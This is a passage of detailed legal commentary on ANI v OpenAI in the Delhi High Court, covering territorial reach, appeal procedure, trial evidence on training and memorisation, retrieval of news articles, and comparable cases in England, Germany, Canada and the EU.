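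The link between training and answers is also hard to reconcile with the fair-dealing finding. Justice Bansal held that training was private because OpenAI keeps its training data closed to outsiders, and he treated the public answers as a separate matter. But when he applied the Act, he declined to separate the training from those answers. The legal tests are different, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other, but the Division Bench may want an explanation. OpenAI benefits if the court separates training from answers for both purposes, and ANI benefits if it links them for both.

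Justice Bansal concluded only that "it cannot be said at this stage" that the training claim would involve applying the Act outside India. He refused to rule the claim out, but he did not decide that the Act governs it. According to *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), a note by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, whether the Act governs all aspects of overseas training remains open for trial. Conventus Law overstated the finding when it concluded that a foreign AI company cannot escape Indian copyright jurisdiction simply by locating its servers abroad.

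### How a winner can challenge a finding

Reuters calls OpenAI's document of 21 November a filing, while Mint, in a short report, calls it an appeal. The difference matters because OpenAI won in July, and in Indian civil procedure a party appeals a court's decision, not a finding behind it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Banarsi v. Ram Phal* (2003).

Once the loser appeals, however, the winner can challenge a finding it dislikes. Order XLI, Rule 22 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets it defend the result and also argue that the judge should have decided a particular issue in its favour. It may do this in its reply or in a cross-objection, a formal challenge filed within the other side's appeal. Since 1976 the rule has expressly allowed a party that won overall to file a cross-objection against a single finding. In *Ravinder Kumar Sharma v. State of Assam* (1999), the Supreme Court held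 that such a party may attack the finding without filing a cross-objection. The rule is written for final decrees, but Order XLIII extends it, as far as it fits, to appeals from interim orders.

The dates also make a separate appeal unlikely. The Commercial Courts Act allows 60 days to appeal, and OpenAI filed 120 days after the July order. A cross-objection is normally due within a month of notice of the hearing, but the court can allow more time. Mishra reported that in September the Division Bench directed OpenAI to respond to ANI's appeal. OpenAI therefore probably raised the territorial point in that response or in a cross-objection, and the judges can consider it either way. If ANI withdrew its appeal, however, the court could still decide a cross-objection, while an argument in the response would lapse.

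OpenAI has good reason to raise the point now, even though the July finding will not bind the trial judge. If ANI persuades the Division Bench that training is not fair dealing, OpenAI will need another ground to argue that the training claim is weak. It also has an interest in removing a finding that other Indian publishers could cite against it.

### Getty Images in England

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, brought a claim like ANI's in England against Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copying its pictures to train the model. In December 2023 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused to dismiss the training claim early, because the parties disputed where the training took place and the court needed evidence to decide. Getty dropped the claim near the end of the trial in June 2025, having found no evidence that the training took place in Britain.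 Scaria mentioned this to the Delhi court in support of OpenAI's position on territory.

Because Getty dropped its claim, the English court did not decide whether taking pictures from a British website could bring foreign training under British law. Justice Bansal provisionally accepted roughly that argument for India. A dropped claim carries less weight than a ruling would, but Getty was well funded and had specialist lawyers, and it still gave up the claim without testing the argument.

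Getty pursued a different claim, that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" which Stability had imported into Britain. In November 2025 the judge rejected this claim because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal this point to the Court of Appeal, but the appeal does not revive the training claim. An Indian publisher might make a similar importation claim, since India's Act also forbids importing infringing copies. It would face an extra difficulty with ChatGPT, because users send questions to OpenAI's servers and do not download the model.

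Canadian publishers have done better so far. Torstar, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail and other publishers are suing OpenAI in Ontario over the scraping of their articles and the training of its models. OpenAI argued that most of the alleged infringement fell outside the territorial reach of Canada's Copyright Act. According to *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026), a note by the Canadian law firm Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala, the Court of Appeal for Ontario rejected this argument because the publishers had a "good arguable case" that the alleged breach was sufficiently connected to Ontario through OpenAI's business there. Like the July order, this ruling lets the case proceed on a fairly low threshold. It does not establish that Canadian law covers the training.

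### What each result would mean

The practical effect of a ruling on territory will depend on what the courts decide about fair dealing. The table shows which developers would need an Indian publisher's permission under Indian law to train on its articles.

| | Research exception covers training | Research exception does not cover training |
|---|---|---|
| Act applies to training abroad | None | All |
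| Act does not apply to training abroad | None | Only those that copy the articles in India |

If OpenAI won on territory and ANI won on fair dealing, only foreign training would be free of the Act, which would put Indian AI companies at a disadvantage. A start-up that copied news articles onto servers in Bengaluru would need licences, while OpenAI could train on the same articles in Texas without them and sell the resulting service in India, one of its biggest markets by number of users. Justice Bansal refused the injunction partly to protect the language models that Indian companies are developing, and he mentioned the one that Sarvam AI launched in February 2026.

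Indian AI firms could respond by renting servers abroad, but they would have to collect the text there as well as train on it, and the move would not excuse copies they had already made in India. An Indian company that further trained an American model on local news would have the same problem if it did that work in India. A foreign developer that moved its training to India would also lose the advantage of training abroad.

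If OpenAI won on this question, publishers would lose the training claim against the largest developers but keep the output claim, because ChatGPT delivers its answers in India. The training could still be unlawful elsewhere, since American courts would judge copying in America under American law.

If OpenAI loses the argument on territory, it can still defeat the training claim, but it and other foreign developers will depend on the research exception and on Justice Bansal's contested reading of "private". According to Scroll.in, ANI is seeking 2 crore rupees (20 million) in damages, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to delete ANI's material from OpenAI's systems would be more troublesome, as would similar suits from other publishers.

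Justice Bansal relied on two connections to India, taking articles from an Indian website and delivering answers to Indian users, without saying whether either alone would bring a foreign developer under the Act. If taking the articles is enough, the Act would cover a Brazilian company with no customers in India. If delivering answers to Indian users is what counts, the Act would not cover that company, but a London newspaper might argue that Indian law governs OpenAI's training on its articles too, since India protects most foreign works under international treaties.

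## What has to be proved at the trial?

Even if the appeal judges side with ANI on fair dealing and on training abroad, ANI will still have to prove its facts, and so far it has proved few of them. The appeal concerns only the injunction, and the suit itself is at an early stage. OpenAI has filed its written statement, the formal defence, but when Justice Bansal ruled in July, the parties had not yet presented evidence at trial or cross-examined witnesses. According to the Delhi High Court's July order, he framed the four questions of November 2024 for the interim application, so the trial may address different ones.

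ANI must prove that it owns particular articles and that OpenAI copied them, because otherwise there is nothing for a court to excuse as fair dealing. Proving both would not defeat the research exception as Justice Bansal reads it. But evidence that ChatGPT gives users ANI's text, or that ANI has lost business, might defeat it, because he found the dealing fair partly for lack of such evidence.

### Were ANI's articles in the training data?

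OpenAI admitted in its replies to the two *amici*, and in its written submissions of 28 March 2025, that it stored ANI's articles at least temporarily. But the July order does not list the articles or estimate their number. A stored article was also not necessarily used to train a model, since developers filter the text they collect and discard some of it before training.

ANI's examples did not help show that OpenAI had trained its models on ANI's reports. By OpenAI's count, they involved 14 articles, all published in August or September 2024, after the training cut-offs for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models available to ANI before it sued. LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, by two scholars at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad, calls this mismatch a "clean, near-dispositive fact". That is right for those 14 articles, but OpenAI could still have trained on reports that ANI published before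 the cut-offs, and ANI offered no examples involving those.

That mistake should be fairly easy to correct. ANI can list reports that it published before April 2022, when GPT-4's training ended, and ask OpenAI whether it stored them. It can also search the Common Crawl archive for copies of its own pages. Any copies would show only that OpenAI could have obtained the pages that way, but they would give ANI specific articles to ask about.

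ANI could also challenge the training cut-off dates. The July order does not state whether they also cover the later round of training on sample instructions. The 14 articles came too late for GPT-4o but not for later models, so they might become relevant again. OpenAI's block on ANI's website, which the two companies date to different points in September and October 2024, may have kept some of the articles out of the training data, but ANI's subscribers may have published the same reports. But ANI would need to plead a claim about later models expressly, because a trial judge may be as strict about pleading as Justice Bansal was over retrieval.

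The number of articles also matters. OpenAI argued that ANI's material was a minuscule part of its training data. The Federation of Indian Publishers replied that a court should compare what OpenAI took with the owner's work, not with everything OpenAI collected. The Federation has the better argument on infringement, since a person who copies a whole article has taken all of it, however many other articles they also copy. ANI's share of the training data may still matter when a court works out what the copying was worth.

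### Does ChatGPT retain ANI's text?

Justice Bansal did not accept ANI's claim that OpenAI permanently stores ANI's articles to repeat them. He added that these were, at best, "disputed questions which can only be determined during trial". OpenAI calls such repetition a rare glitch that it is working to fix, and says its models cannot consult their training data after the main phase of training. ANI says the models keep its text in numerical form and decode it to write their answers. Ramanujan thought a trial would have to determine whether the training process makes further copies, and whether converting text into tokens and vectors itself infringes copyright.

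Justice Bansal's doubts rested partly on evidence from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the Llama models. Meta's expert tried to make the models reproduce the authors' books and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks. The plaintiffs' own expert got 50 in 60% of tests from the model that reproduced the most. Justice Bansal concluded that even a plaintiff's expert could extract only insignificant amounts. That is a reasonable reading of *Kadrey*, but the tests were of another company's models, which Meta had specifically trained not to recite text. The tests also concerned books, in which 50 words are negligible, whereas they would make up a quarter of a 200-word agency report.

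He also quoted research that Scaria had cited, in which deliberate attempts at extraction recovered about 0.03% of a sample of training images, mostly images that appeared more than 100 times in the data. Results for images may not fully carry over to text. The finding about duplicates may also help ANI, because its reports appear on many sites. OpenAI might answer that it removes duplicates before training, but ANI cannot check that from outside the company.

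To prove memorisation, ANI needs articles published before the cut-off dates and answers ChatGPT gave with search switched off. It should run each prompt many times and record the model and the date, because OpenAI has filed a document to show that the same prompt produces different answers for different users. The articles need to consist mainly of ANI's own prose. Long quotations raise the question of who owns the words, and Justice Bansal thought the threshold for showing substantial similarity is higher for news than for more creative writing.

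The parties will contest the choice of prompts. *ANI v OpenAI*, a commentary posted on Google Groups, argues that recitation mostly follows adversarial prompting, so the user who publishes the result may be liable but the developer is not. That argument concerns responsibility for an answer, and it is weaker on whether the model has retained the text, since a forceful prompt cannot make a model recite a long passage it never learned. This is presumably why both sides' experts in *Kadrey* tried so hard to extract the books. A sensible trial judge would use forceful prompts to decide what the model contains and ordinary ones to decide what its users receive.

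### The song lyrics in Munich

A German case against OpenAI provides an example of better evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued over German song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA's favour and, according to ANI, granted an injunction.

As Justice Bansal describes the Munich ruling, GEMA had expressly excluded ChatGPT's online search function from its claim. ChatGPT still reproduced the lyrics word for word, repeatedly, in response to prompts that were not adversarial. The court found as a fact that the models had memorised the lyrics, and held OpenAI liable for answers identical or substantially similar to them. It inferred that if a system cannot look up a text and nobody has given it the words, an exact copy must come from training.

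Justice Bansal distinguished the case on two grounds. The first was that the dates of ANI's examples rule out memorisation, which seems plainly right. The second was that ANI had not obtained a substantial copy even with detailed, repeated prompts that included the word "exactly". This is less convincing, because the first question in the Chopra exchange was an ordinary one. But it hardly affected the outcome, since the answers copied little of ANI's article.

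Neither ground would help OpenAI against a properly designed test on older articles. When ANI cited an American decision about a song, Justice Bansal answered that writing lyrics ordinarily involves more creativity than reporting events. OpenAI could distinguish the Munich ruling on lyrics in the same way, and a foreign regional court's decision does not bind an Indian judge anyway. That argument would address how much protection a news report deserves, but it would not explain how a model came to reproduce one.

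A successful test would also help ANI with the training claim, because it would identify articles that the model had learned. It would undermine the judge's finding that OpenAI uses the articles only for training, which he based partly on ANI's failure to show that ChatGPT communicates exact copies to the public. OpenAI could reply that the model learned the text from a subscriber's website. The wording would still be ANI's, but ANI would have to adjust its argument on territory, which starts with OpenAI taking articles from ANI's own site in India.

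### Who owns each article?

OpenAI accepts that news reports can be original literary works, but it disputes that ANI owns everything on its website. Under Section 17 of the Copyright Act, the author of a work is ordinarily its first owner, with exceptions that include some work by employees.

ANI produced a sample "Professional Services Agreement", under which it owns the articles, interviews, pictures and video that its personnel create. That satisfied Justice Bansal for the interim application, but he left challenges over individual works to the trial. The sample shows what ANI normally agrees with its journalists, but not that the writer of a particular report in 2019 had signed such a contract. ANI will need to match each article in its claim to an author and a contract, which is tedious but should be possible if it has kept its records. ANI would be sensible to sue over a few hundred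 well-documented articles rather than the whole archive.

Quotations are a more serious problem. Justice Bansal found that Neeraj Chopra's mother owned both her quoted words and the right to translate them from Hindi. He listed the titles of eight articles in a table. Seven have somebody's quoted words in the headline, and the eighth is the interview with Chopra's mother. ANI therefore chose examples in which much of the value probably lies in what other people said.

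ANI tried to meet this difficulty with *Walter v. Lane*, a 1900 House of Lords decision that rewarded newspaper reporters' labour by giving them copyright in their reports of public speeches. But in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, a dispute over edited law reports, India's Supreme Court rejected labour alone as a basis for copyright and required skill and judgment. ANI can still argue that choosing English words for a Hindi interview takes skill. It can also argue that Section 17(cc), the provision on speeches that the judge applied by analogy, covers public addresses and not conversations with a reporter. Both arguments are reasonable, but ANI could avoid the dispute by relying on reports that its staff wrote in their own words.

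Some of those may also get little protection. Scaria told the court that much news might fail the Indian test of originality, and that when a fact can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright may not protect the expression either. Copyright in a two-line report that a stock index opened higher would be hard to defend, while a long account of a court hearing or an election rally should be easier.

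### Has ANI lost readers or subscribers?

Justice Bansal found that ANI had offered only "bare averments" of lost business, meaning unsupported assertions. Intepat advises owners who seek an interim injunction to bring evidence of lost subscribers, syndication or readers that was recorded at the time. At trial, such evidence would be relevant to both whether the dealing was fair and how much OpenAI should pay.

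Most of this information, unlike the contents of the training data, is in ANI's own files. ANI knows which customers cancelled, what they paid before and after, how many people visited its website and what advertisers spent there. It produced none of this in 20 months of litigation, which suggests either poor preparation or a loss too small to show up in the accounts.

ANI would have to connect its losses to ChatGPT. Figures alone would not do that, because a news website can lose visitors for many reasons, including changes at search engines and competition from video. The connection looks hard to prove for syndication, because ANI's customers are newspapers and broadcasters, which are unlikely to replace a news feed with a chatbot's answers. They might pay less for the feed if their own readers moved to ChatGPT, but a court would then have to trace ANI's loss through another company's business.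 Lost advertising on ANI's own website could be linked to ChatGPT more directly. OpenAI's records of how often users click the links beneath an answer would be useful evidence, because Justice Bansal relied on the fact that ChatGPT refers readers back to ANI's site.

The loss also has to come from the use ANI complains of. If readers stay away because ChatGPT summarises this morning's news, the loss comes from retrieval, which raises a separate legal question, and not from the copies OpenAI made for training. The July order does not strictly separate the two. When the judge asked whether training competes with ANI, he looked at ChatGPT's answers to people searching for daily news and decided that they were no substitute for ANI's articles. If the court can consider those answers in OpenAI's favour, ANI can fairly argue that it should also consider any harm they cause.

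ANI also claimed that OpenAI's conduct limits ANI's ability to sell AI services, such as summaries of its reports. This claim does not depend on past losses, and Justice Bansal did not address it. To prove it, ANI would need to show a product, a customer who chose ChatGPT instead, or at least a dated business plan.

### Stories that ANI never published

Mishra reports ANI's allegation that ChatGPT attributed to it statements and news developments that it had never published. This could do more damage than copying to an agency that sells reliable reports to other newsrooms. The July order mentions the problem only in summarising ANI's reliance on *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, an American suit by news and magazine publishers against the AI company Cohere. ANI cited that decision to argue that inventing articles and crediting them to a publisher amounts to passing off, the legal wrong of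 presenting one's own goods as somebody else's.

Justice Bansal dealt only with the part of *Cohere* that concerned copying. He noted that the publishers had given 75 examples, 50 of which were allegedly word-for-word copies, and that the American judge had merely refused to dismiss their claim at the outset. He made no finding on stories invented by Cohere or ChatGPT.

An invented story attributed to ANI copies nothing from it, so the story is hard to challenge as copyright infringement. ANI could instead claim passing off, to which the copyright exceptions in Section 52 would be no defence. It could then lose on training and outputs but still win on passing off, provided its pleading supports the claim and the trial judge adds a question about it.

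ANI can collect much of the evidence itself. It would need the prompt, the full answer, the date and the model, and a search of its archive to show that the story never ran. It should also check its subscribers' websites, in case ChatGPT repeated a report that a subscriber had altered but left under ANI's name. It is harder to show that the false credit harmed ANI's reputation. A complaint from a customer who believed an invented story would be stronger evidence of that than screenshots made by ANI's lawyers.

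### Getting evidence from OpenAI

ANI can list its reports, but only OpenAI knows which of them its crawlers fetched and which its filters kept. Unless OpenAI volunteers this information, ANI will have to ask the court to order OpenAI to produce records. If ANI requested the whole training set, OpenAI could object that it runs to hundreds of billions of words and is commercially secret. ANI would do better to ask for logs of crawler visits to its website, the web addresses in each training set that match its own or its subscribers' pages, and any records of the duplicates that OpenAI removed.

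Two of OpenAI's statements should help ANI. OpenAI accused ANI of seeking a speculative finding about unidentified works, but it has admitted storing ANI's articles, so it cannot easily call a request to identify them speculative. It also told the court that American law obliges it to preserve its training data. If so, the data should still exist, although the duty may not cover everything OpenAI used for GPT-4.

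ANI should also ask who has access to the stored articles. Justice Bansal's finding that the use was private assumes that only the models do. It is surprising that he accepted this without testimony, since people have to collect the data, filter it and fix it when it breaks. Access by a few engineers probably would not make the use public, but his reasoning would be hard to defend if OpenAI shared the articles with contractors or used them to build another product. He said only that nobody had shown him such a use, and ANI could hardly have known of one.

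OpenAI could avoid much of this by making a broader admission that it stored every free article on ANI's website up to a given date. ANI would then have less reason to inspect anything, and the argument over training could be mainly about the law, where OpenAI is currently ahead. But if OpenAI lost, it would have to pay for more articles.

### What ANI could win

If a copyright owner proves infringement, Section 55 of the Copyright Act entitles it to an injunction, damages and "accounts", meaning an order that the infringer hand over its profits from the infringement. If the trial judge agrees that training is fair dealing, ANI gets none of these on the training claim, however many of its articles it proves OpenAI copied.

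Damages are the most realistic remedy, and ANI's licence offer gives the court a figure to start from. An account of profits would be much harder to obtain, because ANI would have to show that OpenAI profited from using its articles and then separate that profit from what every other text in the training data contributed. OpenAI's argument that ANI's articles are a minuscule fraction of that data would count strongly in OpenAI's favour.

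A permanent injunction could stop OpenAI from collecting ANI's reports. Because OpenAI has itself blocked ANI's website, the injunction would mainly affect copies on subscribers' websites.

ANI also wants OpenAI to delete its works, "in whatever form" OpenAI holds them. The court would have to reconcile such an order with the American duty to preserve the data, perhaps by delaying the deletion until that duty ends. But ANI itself told Justice Bansal that nobody can remove an article from a model once it has been used in training. If that is right, deleting the stored files would not change the trained models, and ANI would have to ask the court to make OpenAI withdraw or retrain them. A judge who thought even a temporary injunction too disruptive for ChatGPT's users would be unlikely to order that over one agency's articles, and would probably award money instead.

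## May a chatbot fetch and summarise news when a user asks?

A publisher could lose the argument about training and still have a claim over retrieval, the fetching of web pages to answer a user's question. The retrieval claim may be the more valuable one. Legal 500's *Can A Publisher Say No To AI?* (2026) points out that a retrieval tool processes a fresh copy of the work each time it answers, and that its output competes far more directly with the article than a model's general knowledge does. Someone who asks what happened in Parliament this morning wants today's report, and if ChatGPT's summary is good enough, that person won't open the newspaper's page or see its advertisements.

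ANI raised this argument late. According to *ANI v OpenAI*, a commentary by the law student Vishno Sudheendra, ANI's counsel told the court on 20 March 2026, a week before the hearings ended, that ChatGPT's web search was drawing readers away from ANI. By then, OpenAI had blocked ANI's website, and when a user asked for news from ANI alone, ChatGPT replied that it could not provide it.

### What Justice Bansal decided

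In the Delhi High Court's July order, Justice Bansal provisionally found that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles. That finding does not depend on where ChatGPT got the text, so it holds even if ChatGPT had just fetched the articles, as he thought likely.

ANI's plaint, the document that sets out its claim, did not allege that retrieval infringes copyright. Ramanujan said that question should go to trial. The judge therefore did not decide whether fetching a page itself infringes copyright, or what would happen if an answer followed an article more closely.

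His comparison of ChatGPT's sentences with ANI's headlines is of little help in judging an answer that draws on the body of a long article. ANI's headline about the Bangalore metro and ChatGPT's version both gave the cabinet's approval, the two corridors, the 44.65 km and the 31 stations. There are few ways to put those facts in a sentence, so he was probably right to find no copying.

Developers will quote the judge's view that ChatGPT's news answers work like an AI-enabled search engine and do not replace ANI's articles. But he had no figures on web traffic and was deciding a different question, whether training was fair.

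OpenAI also cannot extend his fair-dealing finding to retrieval. That finding depended on the training copies staying private, whereas retrieved text goes almost immediately into an answer for a member of the public. OpenAI might do better with the exception for reporting current events in Section 52(1)(a)(iii), which is also open to businesses. It would have to persuade a court that a chatbot is reporting events when it rewrites someone else's report, and that the dealing was fair. Competition with the publisher would make fairness much harder to show for a news summary than for training.

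### The copy made when a page is fetched

To use an article, ChatGPT's software has to download at least part of the page. A publisher can argue that this alone is infringement, because Justice Bansal treated even temporary storage as reproduction. If that is right, the publisher does not have to show that the answer resembles the article.

Developers could invoke two exceptions that Justice Bansal did not have to consider. Section 52(1)(b) permits transient or incidental storage "purely in the technical process of electronic transmission or communication to the public". Section 52(1)(c) permits such storage for providing "electronic links, access or integration", unless the owner has expressly prohibited this. A developer could also point out that every web browser copies a page to show it. In a 2013 case about the news-monitoring service Meltwater, the UK Supreme Court held that customers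 who merely viewed its reports online needed no licence for the temporary copies on their computers. The EU Court of Justice agreed the next year.

A chatbot is only partly comparable to a browser, because it uses the copy to write something for another person. That makes it more like Meltwater, which still needed a licence for its service, than like Meltwater's customers. It is also hard to describe such use as "purely" a step in transmission. The exception for links fits a list of search results better than a summary, and it does not apply where the owner has expressly prohibited the access. A publisher's refusal may therefore have more legal effect on retrieval than on training.

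Sudheendra offers another defence of retrieval, arguing that the system converts text into vectors and so uses only the statistical relationships between words, which copyright does not protect. Many systems do use vectors to find a relevant passage, but they usually then give the model the passage itself, and the model writes its answer from the publisher's wording.

A trial judge would need to know how long the copy lasts, because a page held for a few seconds is plausibly transient but one kept in a search index for weeks is not. The judge would also need to know where the servers are, since OpenAI could argue, as it does about training, that the Indian Copyright Act doesn't cover a copy made in America.

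### How closely may an answer follow the article?

Even if the fetching is lawful, the answer may reproduce too much. Section 14 protects a work "or any substantial part thereof". Under *R.G. Anand*, the Supreme Court decision that Justice Bansal followed, a court asks whether someone who has seen both works would get an "unmistakable impression" that the later one is a copy. Anyone may use facts, but a "literal imitation" of the wording with a few variations infringes.

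Suppose a news agency publishes a 600-word report about a village in Assam that lost its only bridge in a flood and built another from bamboo. A user asks ChatGPT what happened. ChatGPT answers in 80 words of its own and links to the report. The answer gives the date of the flood, the number of families cut off, the nine days the villagers took to build the new bridge and the state's promise to replace it by March.

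This answer almost certainly does not infringe the right of reproduction. The agency's reporter may have spent two days finding those facts, but that labour no longer earns copyright under Indian law. A reader would see that both texts describe the same events, which *R.G. Anand* treats as inevitable when two writers cover one subject. The agency's best reply is that the Act also reserves the right of adaptation, defined to include "any abridgement". ANI argued in general terms that ChatGPT's answers were adaptations. A developer would answer that an abridgement condenses the author's text, whereas this summary only restates what happened.

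Now suppose the user asks what mornings at the bridge are like, and ChatGPT paraphrases three paragraphs of the report, about 200 words, almost sentence by sentence. The reporter wrote, "By six the children are queuing, shoes in hand, waiting for the planks to stop swaying." ChatGPT writes, "At six the pupils line up, holding their shoes, until the planks stop swaying." Even if ChatGPT changes nearly every word, it keeps the details the reporter chose, their order and the structure of the sentences.

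Here the agency should win, even under the higher threshold for news that Justice Bansal favoured, because reporters describing that bridge would not all notice the shoes. OpenAI would probably argue that a court must compare the works as wholes and that 400 words of the report are missing. In ANI's case it relied on *Star India v. Leo Burnett*, in which the Bombay High Court refused to compare selected parts of a television serial with an advertisement. But the judge there expressly left open whether copying one striking scene could infringe copyright. A rule that let people copy a third of an article would also deprive the words "any substantial part" of most of their effect. The agency would have a weaker case if the three paragraphs were mainly quotations from villagers, because Justice Bansal thought that speakers own their words.

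The example also shows why copyright may disappoint publishers. Only the 80-word summary is lawful, but it could easily lose the agency more visits than the close paraphrase, because it tells most readers all they wanted to know. Developers say that links send readers back to the source, and the judge gave them credit for this. Links help a developer argue that its use is fair, but they don't change whether it copied the text. They also do little for the publisher if readers have no reason to click them.

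### Does an answer communicate the article to the public?

Section 14 separately reserves the right to communicate a work to the public. Section 2(ff) defines this as making a work available for the public to see, hear or enjoy "by any means of display or diffusion". The definition includes making a work available for people to view at times and places they choose, even if nobody does. A publisher would say that this describes a chatbot that shows passages from an article to anyone who asks.

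The LiveLaw commentary predicts that future disputes will focus on the right of communication to the public, because the publisher need not prove that the developer copied or stored anything. It says that Justice Bansal left the matter open. He did so for retrieval in general, but when he compared ANI's articles with ChatGPT's answers, he expressly considered both reproduction and communication to the public, and rejected both claims for lack of similarity. A publisher relying on the communication right must therefore still show similarity. ChatGPT communicates an article only if its answer contains the article or a substantial part of it, and the 80-word summary of the bridge report does not.

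The right of communication to the public is useful against a chatbot answer that closely paraphrases an article. Users in India receive the answer there, wherever the servers are, so the publisher can largely avoid the argument about territory. The exceptions for transient storage would not help the developer, since they excuse the stored copy but not the answer.

Guadamuz writes on TechnoLlama that he does not consider retrieval a communication to the public, though he does not explain why there. He also co-wrote *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues, 2026), which studies the leading European case and examines whether chatbot summaries of press articles infringe publishers' rights. Google, the defendant in that case, funded the study. Developers could argue that a free article is already open to everyone online, so the chatbot reaches no "new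 public". That test comes from European case law, and nothing in Section 2(ff) requires a new audience.

A developer might also argue that the user, who wrote the question, is responsible for the answer, as Sudheendra argues for memorised text. He cites *MySpace v. Super Cassettes*, in which the Delhi High Court held that a platform is liable for its users' infringement only if it actually knows of it, not if it merely suspects it. But MySpace's users uploaded the infringing material themselves. When ChatGPT answers an ordinary question about the news, OpenAI's own software picks the page and writes the text, so a publisher can sue OpenAI for its own act.

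### Like Company v. Google

The most advanced foreign case on these questions is *Like Company v. Google Ireland*, the first about generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs news websites in Hungary, complains about answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave between June 2023 and May 2024. The publisher's example, according to Mondaq's *CJEU To Rule On AI Chatbots And Copyright In Landmark Case*, is a detailed summary of an article about a singer who planned to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot's text as "partially identical" to the publisher's. Like Company says such answers replace visits to its sites. Google says any similarity is incidental or the result of hallucination, and also relies on the "new public" argument and the European exception for temporary copies.

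On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. ANI's case had much the same gap in evidence. But Szpunar thought that retrieving an article and reusing it in an answer may infringe a press publisher's rights.

The Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* sets out the Advocate General's test. For copying, he first asks whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, in particular by bypassing a paywall or another effective technical barrier. He then asks whether the answer merely reports facts or recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the user no longer needs to read the original. A chatbot that repeatedly reuses expression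 in this way when answering related questions normally also infringes the publisher's right to make the article available to the public. The provider is responsible if such use is built into its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

Under this test, the 80-word summary would again be lawful if the chatbot had accessed the report lawfully. The outcome for the close paraphrase is less certain than under Indian law, because a reader who had seen three paragraphs might still need the rest. Szpunar's approach to repeated answers would be useful in India because it addresses the objection that each answer goes to only one person.

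Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, quote Google welcoming the adviser's view that European law generally permits training on publicly available material. The European Publishers Council, in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), welcomes his view that rewording an article does not necessarily remove the need for permission.

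The opinion does not bind the court, which usually follows its advisers. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the case as still under deliberation, and Landauro and Foo expect a judgment in the coming months. Even a clear win for Like Company would not bind the court in Delhi, though publishers could cite it there. In 2019 the EU gave press publishers a right over online uses of their publications, in addition to ordinary copyright, and India has no such right. An Indian publisher must also prove that it owns the copyright in each article. However, European and Indian law distinguish facts from expression in much the same way.

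American publishers have also sued over retrieval. The publishers in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* allege that Cohere's system used retrieval to deliver word-for-word copies of their articles. ANI told Justice Bansal that the New York judge in that case had also accepted that summaries could infringe if they substitute for the articles. That goes further than anything in the July order, but she was deciding only whether the claim could proceed. Dow Jones and the New York Post brought a similar suit in October 2024 against Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from pages it retrieves. An early ruling, in August 2025, concerned whether the New York court could hear the case.

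### Can ANI still raise retrieval?

ANI can ask to amend its plaint to cover retrieval. Under Order VI, Rule 17 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court may allow an amendment at any stage if it is needed to decide the real dispute between the parties. In *Life Insurance Corporation v. Sanjeev Builders* (2022), the Supreme Court said courts should generally be liberal in granting such requests. Retrieval involves the same parties, the same product and many of the same articles, so ANI has a good argument for including it in this suit.

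The rule becomes much stricter once the trial begins. ANI would then have to show that it could not have raised the matter earlier despite due diligence. That would be close to impossible, because its own counsel argued the point in March 2026. In *Vidyabai v. Padmalatha* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a trial starts when witnesses' written evidence is filed. The parties had not reached that stage in July, so ANI should apply soon. A copyright owner also has only three years from an infringement to claim damages. ANI's examples date from the second half of 2024, so from late 2027 OpenAI could object that a new claim over them is too late.

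Even with an amendment, ANI would still need ChatGPT answers that closely follow its articles. OpenAI's block makes new examples harder to obtain, except where ChatGPT finds the same report on a subscriber's site. Retrieval is otherwise easier to prove than training. ChatGPT usually links to the pages it has used, and OpenAI's crawlers use different names for collecting training data and for fetching a page for a user, so a publisher can look for the visit in its server records.

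Another publisher can bring the claim without waiting for ANI, but it would have to file its own suit. As CMS notes, the court confined the outside organisations to legal issues, so the Digital News Publishers Association cannot add its members' articles to ANI's case. The publisher would have to plead the fetching, the answer and the communication to the public separately. A newspaper that depends on visits to its own website might be a better claimant than ANI, which earns much of its money from other news organisations. The newspaper could choose long reports by its own staff, save ChatGPT's answers to ordinary questions about them, and compare the number of visits before and after.

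## Does the order cover paywalled, pirated or blocked material, or photographs, video and music?

Anyone could read ANI's articles on its website without paying. In the Delhi High Court's July order, Justice Bansal noted that ANI did not allege that OpenAI had taken them from a pirate site or broken through a paywall. His fair-dealing finding therefore concerns text that its owner had put on the open web. A developer that trained on subscriber-only newspapers, pirated novels or film songs would have to argue that the same reasoning applies. That argument would have some success, because several of the judge's reasons do not depend on where the copy came from.

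### Must the source be lawful?

ANI, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry argued that the exception covers only lawful copies. They relied on an Explanation that Parliament added to Section 52(1)(a) in 2012. The Explanation protects the electronic storage of any work for the listed purposes, including "the incidental storage of any computer programme which is not itself an infringing copy". They read "not itself an infringing copy" as a condition for every stored work. Justice Bansal held that, because of the commas, those words apply only to computer programmes. He added that Parliament had expressly mentioned lawful copies elsewhere in Section 52 when it wanted to require them.

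His reading of the sentence is the more natural one. ANI's reading was also partly circular, since it treated OpenAI's copies as infringing because OpenAI had no licence, but only people without a licence need an exception. Justice Bansal gave the example of a researcher who photocopies a page of a book in a public library. On ANI's reading, the researcher could not scan the same page. But the library presumably bought the book, so the example does not show that a researcher may scan a pirated copy.

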